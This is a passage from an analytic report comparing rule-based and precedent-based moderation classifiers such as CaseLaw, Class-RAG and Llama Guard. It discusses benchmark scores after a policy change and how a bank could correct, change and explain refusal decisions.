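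Moderators change the policy by relabelling cases, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 of the company's own posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual posts about one person that make no claim about a whole sex. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives the percentage of posts that each system placed at the correct level, averaged over the four levels.

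| System | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Class-RAG (trained model with policy and retrieved examples) | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| model trained on the labels | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| model with retrieved examples, labels never updated | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard (general-purpose guardrail) | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| model with written policy only | 49.8 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw's score barely changed while most of the others lost 9 to 13 points, but the comparison was uneven. Lu and colleagues put the new labels in CaseLaw's library and deliberately kept the old ones in the fourth system's library. They don't specify whether Class-RAG, which also has an editable library, received the new labels, or whether they retrained the third system. The test therefore supports relabelling as a way to change a policy, but doesn't show that it works better than retraining on the same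 labels.

It also leaves out the work of relabelling. If the exemptions affected the library as often as the other posts, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases needed new labels, which the moderators had already supplied for the experiment. In normal use, they would have to find and inspect the affected cases. The written policy needed only the four exemptions, but the model that relied on it was the least accurate throughout.

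CaseLaw also did best on CoPro, a public collection of safe and harmful prompts, where it was right 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 84.8% for Class-RAG. But that test involved no change of policy. Lu and colleagues don't report how many posts went to human review. Their scores count such posts as misses, so the average share sent to review under the original policy can't have been above about 16%.

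A bank with 1,000 cases should expect worse results, since CaseLaw scored 83.8 out of 100 with 40,000 cases but only 64.0 with 1,000. The score also fell from 83.8 to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and the system then found only 51.4% of posts with the label it handled worst. The bank's log is also unbalanced, with 865 answers and 135 refusals, or more than six to one. A balanced library would have to omit most of the answers, including many that show where refusals should stop.

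### Fixing a mistake, changing the policy, explaining a refusal

Correcting one case has a small effect when decisions follow the majority label among similar past cases. Suppose nine of a request's 16 neighbours are labelled "refuse" and seven "answer", and staff find that one of the nine is wrong. Relabelling it produces a tie, which is broken by average similarity. Staff would have to relabel two to be sure of reversing the decision. This limits the harm from a bad correction, but makes it slow to fix a mistake that is part of a pattern. By contrast, adding "not D" to the bank's rule changed all 30 debt decisions at once, two of them wrongly.

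The difference is greater for a new policy. Suppose the bank decides to answer questions like the one about the £10,000. With a rule, it deletes "R and O and not D". With a library, it has to relabel 68 refused cases, and any it misses will still count towards refusal. Staff could find them all by searching for cases where R and O are true and P and D are false, but that search is itself a rule, which they could have used as the policy. Relabelling does make staff read the affected cases, and they may find a few they still want to refuse.

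CaseLaw decides by a vote among 16 similar past cases, so listing those cases accurately shows what determined its decision, whereas a model that cites a rule may have decided on other grounds. However, a refused customer can't learn from a list of similar cases which similarity mattered. CaseLaw stores a written reason with each case but counts only the labels in the vote, so the reasons may have nothing to do with why the cases matched. The past cases are also other customers' messages, which the bank could not show without removing personal details.

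Factor-based precedents explain a refusal better than a rule does, because they give the customer an earlier decision to compare with. The bank could tell the customer that it had refused an earlier question with the same features, and that the new one had nothing more in its favour. The customer could then point out a difference, such as a much smaller sum, and staff would have to decide whether it matters.

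### Would it help to use both?

The bank could apply its rule to ordinary requests and use precedents to catch exceptions. Some systems already combine the two. LiSA retrieves past cases along with its written policies, and outscored a system that only retrieved cases. But the gain can be small. In Lu and colleagues' test, Class-RAG beat the trained model without retrieved examples by only 2 points under the original policy and by half a point after the policy changed.

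To find out whether combining the rule with the cases is worth the trouble, the bank would have to compare the combination with each alone. All three should start with the same labelled requests, and the bank should score them on later requests using its own penalties. To test how they handle a policy change, the bank should give each version the same new labels and the same hours of staff time, which neither ModerationBench nor the CaseLaw experiment did.

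The bank would also have to decide in advance what to do when the rule and the precedents lead to different decisions. Suppose the rule is wrong on 40 of 1,000 new requests and differs from the precedents on 50. If the rule were no more likely to be wrong on those 50 than on the rest, an officer who reviewed them all would find only about two mistakes. If it were wrong on 25 of them, the officer could catch more than half of the rule's errors by reading one request in twenty.
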